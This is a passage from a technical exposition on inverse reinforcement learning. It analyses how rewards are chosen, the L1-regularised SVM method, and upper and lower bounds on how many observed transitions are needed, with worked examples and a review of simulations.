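According to Shehab and colleagues, there is no consensus on how to select one reward from the compatible set. Arora and Doshi describe maximum-margin planning, which also looks for a wide margin but compares whole policies. It requires the demonstrator's policy to score higher than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the states the two policies visit.

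Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, returns a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single reward. It starts from a prior, the probability assigned to each reward before seeing any behaviour, and raises the probability of rewards that make the observed actions likely. It usually assumes that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that her probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value. Maximum-entropy IRL makes a similar assumption and selects the reward that makes the observed behaviour most probable. If a commuter always takes the motorway, no such reward exists, because scaling up any reward that favours the motorway makes that choice even more probable.

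Some methods choose a reward by also comparing the demonstrator with other behaviour. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) uses examples of behaviour known to be poor, and selects the reward that most separates the demonstrator from them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do the same with a baseline policy, which can be choosing actions at random. This rules out rewards that score the demonstrator and the baseline equally, though several rewards may still tie for the widest separation.

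Lazzati and Metelli would class the SVM as a "best-case" method. It finds one compatible reward and acts on it, which works well in a new environment if that reward happens to be close to the true one. A worst-case method picks the policy that loses least under the most unfavourable compatible reward, but that policy can be too cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over a bounded set of compatible rewards. If the reward will be used in a changed environment, the worst-case and averaging methods at least account for the ambiguity, while the SVM returns a single reward without showing that others are compatible.

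### Is sparsity evidence about the demonstrator?

Komanduru and Honorio justify sparse rewards by appealing to simplicity. There is some evidence that preferring sparsity helps in classification. Zhu, Rosset and colleagues simulated two classes that differed in only two measurements and then added irrelevant ones. With eight irrelevant measurements, the L1 version of the SVM misclassified 8.4% of new points and the Euclidean version 18%. With none, the two did about equally well (7.3% and 8%).

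In that experiment, the true answer was sparse and there was new data to test the estimate against. In IRL, every reward that satisfies the SVM's constraints with exact data predicts the same behaviour in the same environment, so more observations from that environment cannot show that the sparse reward is wrong. Dong makes a related point about signal processing, where using the L1 norm assumes sparsity without checking whether the particular source is sparse.

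A reward of zero also has no clear meaning here, because adding a constant to the reward in every state doesn't change the behaviour. In effect, the L1 norm favours a reward that is the same in most states. This assumption is sensible for someone walking through a maze to reach the exit, but poor for the commuter, who feels differently about each of the three places. Zhu, Rosset and colleagues note that, in Bayesian terms, the L1 penalty corresponds to a double-exponential prior, which favours a few large values and many near zero. We can't tell whether that prior is right for the demonstrator from her behaviour in one environment.

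Sparsity can be a real hypothesis if stated openly. Shehab and colleagues study demonstrators whose rewards change over time, and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm can establish that no constant reward explains the behaviour over some period, so the data can contradict the assumption that the reward stayed the same. For the L1 SVM, sparsity is better regarded as a convention, unless there is independent reason to think the demonstrator cares about only a few states.

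### When no reward satisfies the constraints

The SVM program sometimes has no solution. If the true margin is β and every entry of the estimated constraint vectors is within ε of its true value, then the reward R* has estimated gaps of at least β − ε. As long as ε is smaller than β, we can scale R* up to satisfy the constraints. So if the solver finds the program infeasible, either some entry is off by at least β, which enough data will fix, or the true problem isn't in the third regime, in which case more data won't help.

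Ng and Russell's program always has a solution, because the zero reward satisfies its constraints. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker warn that the program is likely to return the zero reward when a demonstrator pursues several conflicting goals in turn. They suggest splitting the record where the goal changes and fitting a separate reward to each part, which requires the observer to know or estimate when the changes occur.

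A soft margin allows violations of the constraints but penalises them. It replaces each constraint with F̂_ai · R ≥ 1 − ξ_ai, where the slack ξ_ai is at least zero, and minimises ‖R‖₁ + C Σ ξ_ai. The constant C sets how heavily violations are penalised. Dong gives a similar program for IRL, with a squared Euclidean norm in place of the L1 norm. If the hard-margin program has a solution, the soft-margin program gives the same answer when C is large enough.

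For the earlier two-state demonstrator, who always takes action 1 when action 3 is also available, the hard constraints require B to be worth at least 2.5 more than A and A to be worth at least 10 more than B. No reward can satisfy both. With a soft margin, the solution is the zero reward if C is below 5/3. Above that, the program makes B worth exactly 2.5 more than A, and the slack for action 3 is 1.25. A slack between 0 and 1 only means that the demonstrator's action is better than the alternative by less than the intended margin, but a slack above 1 means that the alternative is better. So the soft margin always produces an answer, but that answer may be the zero reward or a reward under which the observed policy isn't optimal.

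## How many observed transitions are enough?

The L1-regularised SVM uses estimated transition probabilities, so it can return a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal under the estimates but not under the true probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio prove that this is unlikely once the observer has enough data. Their proof tracks how error carries over from the observed counts to the transition probabilities, then to the constraint vectors and the reward.

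They count only observed transitions, because they take the policy as given. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning the policy of a perfectly rational demonstrator would add only one observation per state. Learning the transition probabilities can take millions of observations.

### From counts to transition probabilities

Suppose the observer has a generative model and uses it to sample the next state m times after action a in state i. He estimates each transition probability as the share of the m samples that gave that next state.

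Komanduru and Honorio bound the error of these shares with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which applies to cumulative frequencies. Number the states from 1 to n, and let T(s) be the probability that the next state has a number no greater than s. The inequality gives a probability of at most 2 exp(−2mη²) that the observed T differs from the true T by more than η at one or more states. The probability of a single state j is T(j) − T(j − 1), so if T is within η of the truth at every state, the error in that probability is at most 2η. Setting η = ε/2 puts all the transition probabilities for this state and action within ε of the truth, except with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/2).

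There are nk pairs of a state and an action. The chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their individual chances, 2nk exp(−mε²/2), which is at most δ if

m ≥ (2/ε²) log(2nk/δ).

The logarithm is natural, and m is the number of observations of each state-action pair. With five states, five actions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the observer needs about 138,000 observations of each pair.

Komanduru and Honorio also treat an observer who can't choose where to start. Every trajectory begins in the same state. The observer takes the demonstrator's action there, lands in some state j, tries action a and records the result. If the first step leads to each state with probability at least α, then about αm of the m trajectories pass through j, and Hoeffding's inequality makes it very unlikely that fewer than half that number do. The requirement becomes

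m ≥ (4/(αε²)) log(4nk/δ),

where m now counts two-step trajectories for each action. (The proof also needs m ≥ (2/α²) log(2nk/δ), to make sure there are enough visits. The theorem leaves this out, which is harmless as long as ε² ≤ 2α.)

### How the error grows in the constraint vectors

A constraint vector depends on what happens many steps ahead, so it contains powers of the matrix P_a1:

F_ai = (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …).

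Write P for P_a1 and P̂ for its estimate, and assume that every entry of P̂ is within ε of the truth. The error in the t-th power splits into two parts:

P̂^t − P^t = P̂ (P̂^(t−1) − P^(t−1)) + (P̂ − P) P^(t−1).

In the first part, each row of P̂ averages the errors in the previous power, so the result is no larger than the largest of those errors. In the second part, each entry adds up errors of at most ε, each multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If an action can lead to at most d different next states, there are at most d such errors, so each further power adds at most dε. Since the error in P̂ is at most ε, the error in P̂^t is at most ((t − 1)d + 1)ε.

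The term with γ^j in the constraint vector has three sources of error:

- The demonstrator's action followed by j more steps of her policy contributes at most (jd + 1)ε.
- The j steps of her policy after the alternative action contribute at most ((j − 1)d + 1)ε.
- The alternative action itself contributes at most dε.

These add up to (2jd + 2)ε. (For j = 0 the last two bounds should be 0 and ε, but the total is still 2ε.) We multiply by γ^j and sum over j, using Σγ^j = 1/(1 − γ) and Σjγ^j = γ/(1 − γ)². Every entry of every estimated constraint vector is then within

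ε_F = 2ε ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²

of its true value.

With d = 5, the error can grow by a factor of about 3.5 if γ = 0.1, and by a factor of 920 if γ = 0.9. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the agent cares about many future steps, and the other because estimates for later steps are less accurate.

### From the constraint vectors to the reward

Let R* be a reward with L1 norm 1 and true gaps of at least β. Its estimated gaps are at least β − ε_F, so if ε_F is below β, the reward R*/(β − ε_F) satisfies the SVM's constraints. The SVM's answer R̂ is the smallest reward that does so, which means that its norm is at most 1/(β − ε_F). The true gaps of R̂ are at least 1 − ε_F‖R̂‖₁, by Hölder's inequality, and therefore

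F_ai · R̂ ≥ 1 − ε_F/(β − ε_F) = (β − 2ε_F)/(β − ε_F).

If ε_F is at most β/2, the right-hand side is at least zero and the demonstrator's policy is optimal under the true transition probabilities. It is the only optimal policy if ε_F is strictly below β/2. If ε_F is at most β/3, every true gap is at least 1/2, which is half the minimum the SVM required for the estimated gaps. Because the number of observations grows with the inverse square of the error, guaranteeing an error of at most β/3 takes 2.25 times as much data as guaranteeing β/2.

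### The theorem

Setting ε_F to β/2 means that the transition probabilities must be accurate to within

ε = β(1 − γ)²/(4((d − 1)γ + 1)).

Substituting this into the requirement for two-step trajectories gives Komanduru and Honorio's theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the SVM returns a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is truly optimal, provided that

m ≥ (64/(αβ²)) · (((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²)² · log(4nk/δ).

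Here n is the number of states, k the number of actions, d the largest number of possible next states, and α the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start.

### What the headline leaves out

The abstract of the published paper gives a sample complexity of order d² log(nk). An earlier preprint gives n² log(nk), where n is the number of states, because it allows every state to follow every other. The other quantities in the theorem matter more than n, although the published version makes the problem look easy because n appears only inside the logarithm.

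One of Komanduru and Honorio's simulations has five states, five actions and five possible next states, with γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032. If we set δ = 0.05 and give α its largest possible value, 1/5, the theorem requires about 710 million trajectories for each action. The summary in their discussion section, (d²/β²) log(nk), is fuller than the one in the abstract, but it omits the constants and gives only 7.9 million.

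The margin β has the largest effect in this example. If β were 0.32 instead of 0.0032, the bound would be 10,000 times smaller, or about 71,000. The observer can't calculate β in advance, because it depends on the transition probabilities he is trying to estimate.

The discount factor can matter just as much. With everything else the same, the bound is 34 billion for γ = 0.5 and about 50 trillion for γ = 0.9, which is about 71,000 times the figure for γ = 0.1. Most applications of reinforcement learning use discount factors of 0.9 or more, so γ = 0.1 is a very favourable choice.

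However, it isn't always realistic to keep β fixed while γ changes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses once between two places and then stays there for good. A more patient agent gives more weight to later rewards, so the margin, 1/(1 − γ), is nine times as large at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.1. If β grew like this in the five-state problem, the bound would increase by a factor of about 870 instead of 71,000. But β doesn't grow in the two-state example, where each action has the same effect from both states. The constraint vectors there are (−0.4, 0.4) for every γ, so the margin is always 0.4.

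The bound still depends on the number of states through α. The probabilities of reaching the n states add up to 1, so the smallest of them can't exceed 1/n, and 1/α is at least n. If the starting state is one of the n states and leads to all of them in one step, its row of transition probabilities has n non-zero entries, so d also equals n. The improvement from n² to d² then disappears, and the bound grows at least as fast as n³ log(nk). A smaller d helps only if something outside the process picks the first state, for example by drawing it at random.

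Many ordinary problems fail the one-step condition. In the commuter's world, for example, no single place leads to all three of the junction, the queue and the office in one step. For such a problem the observer needs a random starting state or a generative model. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021) describe the setting more simply in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*. They assume that the observer knows the policy exactly and can sample a transition from any state, and attribute the same assumption to Komanduru and Honorio.

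The two proofs define m differently. In the proof for an observer with a generative model, m is the number of observations of each state-action pair, so the total is nkm. In the proof that uses α, m is the number of two-step trajectories for each action, so the total is km. In the five-state problem, 710 million trajectories for each of five actions make about 3.5 billion. Collecting them would take about an hour in a simulator that produced a million trajectories per second, and more than a century in the physical world at one per second.

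Even a bound that is linear in the number of states can require too many observations to be practical if each state describes many variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Dexter and colleagues argue that no method is likely to avoid this exponential growth without further assumptions. They suggest assuming that the variables fall into small groups that evolve independently. If each group has its own compatible reward, the sum of those rewards is compatible with the whole problem.

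### Why the bound is so loose

The theorem gives a sufficient number of observations, but far fewer may be enough. In the two-state example, with n = k = d = 2, γ = 0.5, β = 0.4, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound is about 415,000 trajectories for each action.

A direct argument shows that far fewer observations are enough for this example. In a process with two states, each estimated constraint vector is a positive multiple of (q, −q), where q is the estimated probability of reaching A under action 1 minus the estimated probability under action 2. If q is negative in both states, the SVM correctly makes B worth more than A. The true difference is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so q is negative unless the estimate is too high by at least 0.4. With m observations of each action in each state, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of such an error by exp(−0.16m) per state. The chance of an error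 in either state is therefore at most 2 exp(−0.16m), which is below the required 0.05 when m = 24. There are four state-action pairs, so the observer needs 96 observations in total.

The table shows how the requirement falls as the argument gets sharper. The third row comes from a modified proof, explained below.

| Argument for the two-state example | Observations that are enough |
|---|---|
| The theorem, with trajectories from one starting state | 415,000 for each action |
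| The same proof, with a generative model | 36,500 for each state-action pair |
| A modified proof, without the factor d | 4,600 for each state-action pair |
| The direct argument | 24 for each state-action pair |

Part of the difference between the first two rows is real, because state A comes up in only one trajectory in five and an observer who can't start there must wait for it. The rest comes from looseness in the proof.

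The theorem requires transition probabilities accurate to within 0.017, although any error below 0.2 would be small enough. The requirement is this strict mainly because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. It allows an error in the transition probabilities to grow by a factor of 12 in the constraint vectors, but for small errors in this example the true factor is at most 2.4. It also assumes that all the errors act in the same direction, and it requires the size of the gaps to be preserved when only their sign matters.

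The factor d² is unnecessary. It appears because the proof bounds the error of each transition probability separately, then adds d errors as if they were all as large as possible and had the same sign. But the probabilities in a row sum to 1, so if some estimates are too high, others must be too low.

To avoid the factor, fix a state j and let V_j(s) be the demonstrator's expected discounted number of visits to j if she starts in s. This number lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The j-th entry of F_ai is the average of V_j over the next states after her action, minus its average after the alternative. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over m observed next states is within t/(1 − γ) of the true average, except with probability at most 2 exp(−2mt²). This bound doesn't depend on how many next states are possible, so the observer can estimate the average without estimating every transition probability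 accurately.

The observer has to estimate V_j as well. Write M = (I − γP)⁻¹ for the matrix of discounted visits and M̂ for its estimate. The two are related by

M̂ − M = γ M̂ (P̂ − P) M.

The columns of M are the true functions V_j, so (P̂ − P)M consists of errors in the same kind of average, each at most t/(1 − γ). Multiplying by M̂ increases them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ). In total, the error in an entry of a constraint vector is at most

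2t/(1 − γ) + 2γt/(1 − γ)² = 2t/(1 − γ)².

Setting this to β/2 and adding up the failure probabilities over all states, actions and choices of j gives

m ≥ (8/(β²(1 − γ)⁴)) log(2n²k/δ)

observations of each state-action pair. With two states, this saves only a factor of about eight over the original proof with a generative model. With 100 states that can all follow one another, five actions and γ = 0.9, it saves a factor of about 22,000.

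Other results also suggest that d² comes from the method of proof. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, 2021) gives a bound for each state-action pair that has no factor for the number of next states, if the rewards to be compared are fixed in advance. The error there is a difference in value in a new environment, so the counts aren't directly comparable. In the continuous setting, Dexter and colleagues describe the transitions with K basis functions and need a number of samples proportional to K². In their proof, the K² factor comes from adding up K separate errors in each row, and the rest of the calculation doesn't multiply the bound on that sum by K again.

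The dependence on γ may also be too pessimistic. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012) study ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the learner estimates the value of each action. They prove that order N log(N/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) observations are enough to estimate all the values to within ε for N state-action pairs, and they prove a lower bound of the same order. Their bound grows with the third power of 1/(1 − γ), while the SVM bound grows with the fourth. Constraint vectors are differences between values, so a similar argument might remove a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the SVM bound, but ε and β measure different things and the result doesn't carry over automatically. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) has since settled the number of observations for ordinary reinforcement learning with a generative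 model up to constant factors, which is far more precise than the SVM bound.

### Checking the answer when β is unknown

The observer doesn't know β, so he can't use the theorem to decide when to stop collecting data. Komanduru and Honorio give him a way to check the reward after computing it. From the number of trajectories, he calculates how large the error in the constraint vectors could be:

ε_F = 2 √((4/(αm)) log(4nk/δ)) · ((d − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)².

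With probability at least 1 − δ, the actual error is no larger than this. If the norm of R̂ is at most 1/ε_F, then 1 − ε_F‖R̂‖₁ is at least zero, so every true gap is at least zero and the reward is compatible. Komanduru and Honorio require a norm much smaller than 1/ε_F, but their proof works as long as it is no larger.

With exact transition probabilities, the norm of the SVM's answer is 1/β. By the same argument, the norm of R̂ is 1/β̂, where β̂ is the margin of the estimated problem. So R̂ passes this check if β̂ is at least as large as the possible error.

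As long as the error is within its bound, β̂ lies between β − ε_F and β + ε_F. The check therefore always succeeds once ε_F is at most β/2, which is when the theorem applies. It can succeed earlier. For example, if the estimated margin equals the true one, the check succeeds as soon as ε_F falls to β, which takes a quarter of the data. In the two-state example, that is about 104,000 trajectories for each action instead of 415,000.

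A reward that fails the check may still be right. After 1,000 trajectories for each action in the two-state example, the SVM's reward is almost certainly compatible, with a norm of about 2.5. But ε_F is then about 4.1, so the check only accepts norms up to 0.24. The reward fails because the theorem's bound on the error is loose. With a generative model and the tighter bound that has no factor d, the same reward would pass after about 1,150 observations of each state-action pair.

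If the observer collects more data whenever the check fails and stops at the first success, each check is another chance to be misled, so δ no longer bounds the total risk. One remedy is to allow a failure probability of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on, which add up to at most δ. This requires few extra observations because the number needed depends on δ only through a logarithm.

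### Why ties would need infinite data

The theorem applies only to problems in the third regime, where some reward makes the demonstrator's actions strictly better than every alternative. A conference reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's paper asked how much this restriction excludes. Formally, it excludes only problems where every compatible reward produces ties. In practice, it also excludes problems with a very small β, because the theorem then requires more data than anyone could collect.

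Komanduru and Honorio treat a tie as the limit where β goes to zero. Their bound goes to infinity in that limit, so they conclude that a tied problem would need infinitely many observations. This doesn't follow from the upper bound alone, which could be too loose near zero. More data still doesn't help the SVM here, but for a more direct reason.

The traveller in the earlier example, who heads for the beach from home and for the museum from the hotel, may end up elsewhere if the transport is unreliable. In this version, heading for the beach from either starting point takes her there with probability 0.6, to the museum with probability 0.3 and to a café with probability 0.1. Heading for the museum swaps the first two probabilities. She stays wherever she ends up. She is equally likely to reach the café either way, so her choices are optimal only if the beach and the museum are worth the same.

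Now suppose that, by chance, the café comes up slightly more often after her own choices than after the alternatives. The estimated difference is 0.004 from home and 0.002 from the hotel. This breaks the tie in the estimated problem, and the SVM can fit both choices by giving the café a reward of about 33 if γ = 0.9. It also makes the beach worth about 0.11 less than the museum, so that the two estimated gaps are equal. Under the true probabilities the café makes no difference, so her choice from home has a gap of about −1/3 and is worse than the alternative.

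With a hundred times as much data, the two errors would typically be about a tenth as large. The SVM would then make the café reward ten times as large, but the gap of −1/3 depends only on the ratio of the two errors. More data doesn't bring that ratio any closer to 1, so the SVM is as likely to be wrong as before. The check does give a warning, because the norm of the reward stays above 1/ε_F and grows as fast.

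*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that for any method, not just the SVM, the number of observations needed grows without limit as β approaches zero, at least for a particular family of problems.

A tie is harmless if the transport always goes where the traveller intends, because one observation of each route then gives the exact probabilities. The estimated problem is tied as well, and the SVM correctly finds no solution. But the observer can't be sure from any finite number of trips that a route never fails.

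## How many observations are unavoidable, and what do simulations show?

Komanduru and Honorio's theorem gives a sufficient number of observations, but that number can be far larger than necessary, as in the two-state example. A lower bound gives a number of observations below which no method can succeed reliably. Komanduru and Honorio proved one in 2021 by constructing a set of IRL problems that require different rewards but generate almost the same data. With too little data, an observer can only guess which problem produced it.

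### A set of loaded dice

Suppose there are n states and two actions. Action 1 leads to each state with probability 1/n, wherever the agent is. Action 2 has the same probabilities, except that it leads to one particular state i with probability 1/n + x and to another state j with probability 1/n − x, where x is small and j depends on the agent's current state. The demonstrator always takes action 1.

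The constraint vector for each state then has x in position j, −x in position i and zeros elsewhere. The factor (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ makes no difference in this case. After one roll of the loaded die the demonstrator goes back to the fair one, and the fair die gives the same chances from everywhere. Her policy is therefore optimal if

x (R(j) − R(i)) ≥ 0 for every state j other than i,

which means that no state is worse than state i. She avoids the loaded die because it takes her to the worst state too often.

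There are n problems of this kind, one for each state that the loaded die might favour. A reward that makes state 3 strictly the worst explains the demonstrator's policy if the die is loaded towards state 3, but not if it is loaded towards any other state. The observer therefore has to find out which state the loaded die favours. Watching the demonstrator doesn't help, because the fair die is the same in all n problems.

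Komanduru and Honorio reach this family through a more general construction. Since the entries of every constraint vector sum to zero, the vectors lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The two researchers place a spherical code, a set of points at least an angle θ apart, on the unit sphere in that space. Joining neighbouring points gives a solid with flat faces. With four states, for example, the sphere is an ordinary three-dimensional one, and twelve well-spread points give an icosahedron with 20 triangular faces.

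Each face gives one IRL problem. The lines from the centre of the sphere to the face form a cone, and Komanduru and Honorio choose action 2 so that the constraint vectors are perpendicular to the sides of the cone and point inwards. All the vectors have the same length ε, which measures how much action 2 differs from action 1. The compatible rewards are then exactly the ones inside the cone, up to an added constant. The reward for the problem points to the middle of the face, and because the cones don't overlap, it isn't compatible with any other problem.

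Both of their explicit bounds use the smallest code, which has n points, all equally far apart, and so n faces. If we line these points up with the n states, we get the loaded dice, with x = ε/√2. A larger code gives many more problems, but its cones are narrower. The same margin β then requires a larger ε, which makes the problems easier to tell apart.

### How little each roll reveals

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how quickly data from one distribution P reveal that they didn't come from another distribution Q:

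D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s. It is the average evidence that one observation from P gives for P over Q, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If P and Q are the same, it is zero.

In this family, each row of action 2's transition probabilities is within ε of the fair die, so two such rows are at most 2ε apart. For distributions this close, the divergence is about half the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the probability of that outcome. No probability is below 1/n − ε, which gives a bound of

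D ≤ ½ (2ε)²/(1/n − ε) = 2nε²/(1 − nε)

per transition. The evidence adds up along a trajectory. A trajectory through m states has m − 1 transitions and so gives at most (m − 1)D.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts this into a probability of error. If one of N problems is drawn at random, each with the same chance, then any method that guesses the problem from the data is wrong with probability at least

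1 − (I + log 2)/log N,

where I is the average information that the data carry about which problem it is. I can't exceed the largest divergence between the data of two problems, which is at most (m − 1)D. The error is therefore at least one half as long as

(m − 1)D ≤ ½ log N − log 2.

With seven states and β = 0.0032, Komanduru and Honorio's construction has ε = 0.0072, and the loaded die lands on its favoured state 14.8% of the time instead of 14.3%. One roll gives at most 0.00075 units of evidence, and the right-hand side of the condition is 0.28. So with up to about 370 observations, every method is wrong at least half the time, averaged over the seven problems. Each method must therefore be wrong at least half the time on at least one of the seven.

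### Two results from one formula

For the smallest code, Komanduru and Honorio set ε = √(n − 2) β. Substituting this into the condition above, with N = n, shows that the error is at least one half whenever

m ≤ (½ log n − log 2)(1 − n√(n − 2) β)/(2n(n − 2)β²) + 1.

This bound is of order log n/(n²β²). It requires β ≤ 1/√(2n(n − 1)(n − 2)), which keeps all the transition probabilities safely above zero. It also requires more than four states, because otherwise ½ log n − log 2 is not positive and the bound is trivial.

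Their other result takes the largest β that this condition allows. The error is then at least one half whenever

m ≤ (n − 1)(½ log n − log 2)(1 − √(n/(2(n − 1)))) + 1,

which is of order n log n. The abstract of the Komanduru and Honorio paper mentions only this version.

For a fixed margin β, the first bound falls as the number of states n grows. The second rises with n because β shrinks roughly as 1/n^1.5, and a smaller margin requires more observations. So the n log n growth doesn't mean that adding states makes a problem with a given margin harder.

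It is also a weak bound unless n is very large, as the formula shows when we put in numbers.

| States | Margin β | Observations up to which every method errs at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.026 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.00072 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 0.000022 | 808 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000007 | about 11,500 |

With fewer than about 3,700 states, the bound is less than one observation per state, which is too few to see what the loaded die does from every state. The version with β is more informative when the margin is far below the largest value allowed. In the example with seven states, it gives a bound of 370 observations, while the n log n formula gives about 1.4.

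### From 370 to 1.4 billion

With seven states, seven actions, γ = 0.1 and β = 0.0032, the upper bound from the previous section is about 1.4 billion if α = 1/7 and δ = 0.05. That is nearly four million times the lower bound. (Komanduru and Honorio derive the lower bound for two actions, but five more copies of the loaded die would make it a problem with seven actions and no easier.)

The real gap is wider, because the lower bound counts all the transitions the observer sees, while the upper bound counts two-step trajectories for each action. For seven actions, that makes a total of about 9.9 billion trajectories. The lower bound also applies to methods that fail half the time, and the upper bound to success 95% of the time, but this difference explains little of the gap because the upper bound depends only logarithmically on the failure probability δ.

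The upper and lower bounds both grow as 1/β², where β is the margin, so in the worst case a problem with a tenth of the margin needs a hundred times as much data. The lower bound is most useful for showing that a better algorithm can't change this.

The upper bound grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. But γ cancels out of the loaded-dice problems, so they can't show whether learning from a more patient demonstrator takes more data. A family of problems in which the demonstrator's next state depended on her current one might give a lower bound that grows with her patience.

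Some of the gap between the bounds is easy to remove. The modified proof in the previous section, which avoids the factor d, needs about 11 million observations of each of the 49 state-action pairs, or 560 million in total. The lower bound can also be raised a little. Komanduru and Honorio use a margin of ε/√(n − 2), but a reward of −1 for the worst state and 0 for the others has an L1 norm of 1 and gives a margin of ε/√2, which is larger when n is above 4. If we define β as the largest achievable margin, ε is only √2 β and the problems are harder to tell apart than their formula assumes. This raises the bound from 370 observations to about 950, and its order becomes log n/(nβ²).

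That still leaves a factor of about 600,000. Much of it probably comes from how much the observer knows in the lower-bound problems. He knows that exactly one state comes up too often wherever the agent rolls, and by how much, so he can pool the rolls from all the states and see which outcome is too frequent. In an ordinary IRL problem he doesn't know this and must compare the actions separately in each state.

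Metelli and colleagues make the related objection that the analysis only covers identifying a reward within a finite set, and doesn't measure how accurately a method recovers all the compatible rewards. They are right about the second point, which is why the bound has little bearing on their own problem. But the finite set doesn't invalidate the bound. A method that works on every IRL problem has to work on these n, so the bound also holds for the general task, though it may be much too low. Their own lower bound uses finite families as well.

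A more serious limitation is that the lower bound applies only to an observer who wants a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one. An observer who would accept any non-constant compatible reward can succeed in n − 1 of the n problems without collecting data, by returning a reward of 1 for state 1 and 0 for every other state. All the states with a reward of 0 tie for worst, so the demonstrator's policy is optimal in every problem except the one where the die is loaded towards state 1. Komanduru and Honorio do have the stricter aim in mind, and the SVM's constraints reflect it.

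In other versions of IRL, the upper and lower bounds are much closer together. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also uses Fano's method, but it counts the demonstrator's own trajectories and assumes that she chooses with some randomness. If actions have deterministic outcomes and the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the paper's lower bound on the error in the weights matches its upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

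### Simulations of the SVM

Because the bounds are so far apart, simulations are the only direct evidence of how many observations the SVM needs in a typical problem. Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random MDPs with five states and five actions, and 30 with seven of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. An appendix to their preprint adds 20 runs with ten states and ten actions.

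They generated the transition probabilities in two ways. The first method drew each row uniformly at random from all probability distributions over the next state. In the second, each action led to a few states with high probability and to the rest with low probability, like a robot that usually goes where it is told but sometimes slips. They used the second method for the main experiments and the runs with ten states, and the first for a further 30 runs with five states. They also checked that every problem had the required margin, so the success rates cover only solvable problems.

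By definition, the demonstrator took action 1 in every state. To estimate the transition probabilities, the simulation started trajectories in random states and chose an action uniformly at random at each step. Each method then computed a reward from the same estimates. A run counted as a success if this reward made action 1 optimal in every state under the true transition probabilities. With seven states and seven actions, this required satisfying all 42 inequalities.

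The SVM's success rate rose with the number of observations and reached nearly 100% shortly after what Komanduru and Honorio call the sufficient number. They seem to mean (n²/β²) log(nk), which is the theorem's rate of growth without its constants and equals about 19 million for seven states and seven actions.

A rough calculation also suggests a figure in the millions. With γ = 0.1, the gap between two actions is close to the difference in the average reward of the next state. When β is 0.0032, the SVM's reward has an L1 norm of around 310, so the rewards of seven states might typically differ from their mean by 50 to 80. Telling a gap of 1 from zero requires a standard error of about 0.4, which takes 30,000 to 80,000 observations of each state-action pair, or 1.5 to 4 million in total. The SVM therefore needs far fewer observations in these problems than the upper bound, but thousands of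 times as many as the lower bound.

Thirty runs are too few to check the guarantee. A method that succeeds 95% of the time would succeed in all 30 about one time in five, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so about one time in 25.

### Why did the other methods do worse?

The preprint compares the SVM only with Ng and Russell's linear program. For the problems with seven states, the published paper adds three more methods:

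- Multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that performs well compared with the demonstrator's, whatever the true reward is.
- Bayesian IRL starts here from a Laplacian (double-exponential) prior, so it shares the SVM's preference for sparse rewards.
- Gaussian-process IRL fits a reward that can be a complicated function of the features of a state.

All four did much worse than the SVM, as Komanduru and Honorio conclude. The comparison is fair for Ng and Russell's program, which has the same aim as the SVM. Its tendency to leave some gaps at zero plausibly explains its poorer results.

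The other three methods were not designed to pass this test. Multiplicative weights produces a reward only as a by-product. Bayesian IRL assumes the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, so a reward can fit her behaviour well overall and still make her action slightly worse than an alternative in one state. Komanduru and Honorio note that the family of methods that includes Gaussian-process IRL has a different objective. Those methods may not recover a Bellman-optimal policy even from the true transition probabilities, in which case more data would not have helped.

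The test is also all or nothing. A reward that slightly violates one of the 42 inequalities fails, just like a reward that gets every state wrong. If we want to reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly, this is the right test, and the SVM is the right kind of method. For someone who wants a policy that performs well, a more useful measure is how much value the learned policy loses, and the other methods might have done better on it.

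### The runs near the lower bound

In 2021 Komanduru and Honorio repeated the comparison of the five methods with seven states and marked the lower bound, about 370 observations, on the graph. They added a second case with β of about 0.0056, testing only Ng and Russell's program and the SVM. The caption gives seven states and seven actions for this case, but the text gives five of each. The difference hardly affects the bound, which is about 117 observations for the larger size and 114 for the smaller.

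Every method succeeded in fewer than half the runs when the number of observations was near or below the lower bound, and improved only well above it. This is very weak evidence for the bound, although Komanduru and Honorio take it as support. In the case with seven states, 370 observations amount to fewer than eight for each state-action pair, from which the observer has to estimate seven probabilities. Any method would do badly with so few, whether the true requirement was 1,000 observations or 10 million. The simulations also used random MDPs rather than loaded-dice problems, so success with 300 observations would not have contradicted the theorem.

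### A nearly myopic demonstrator

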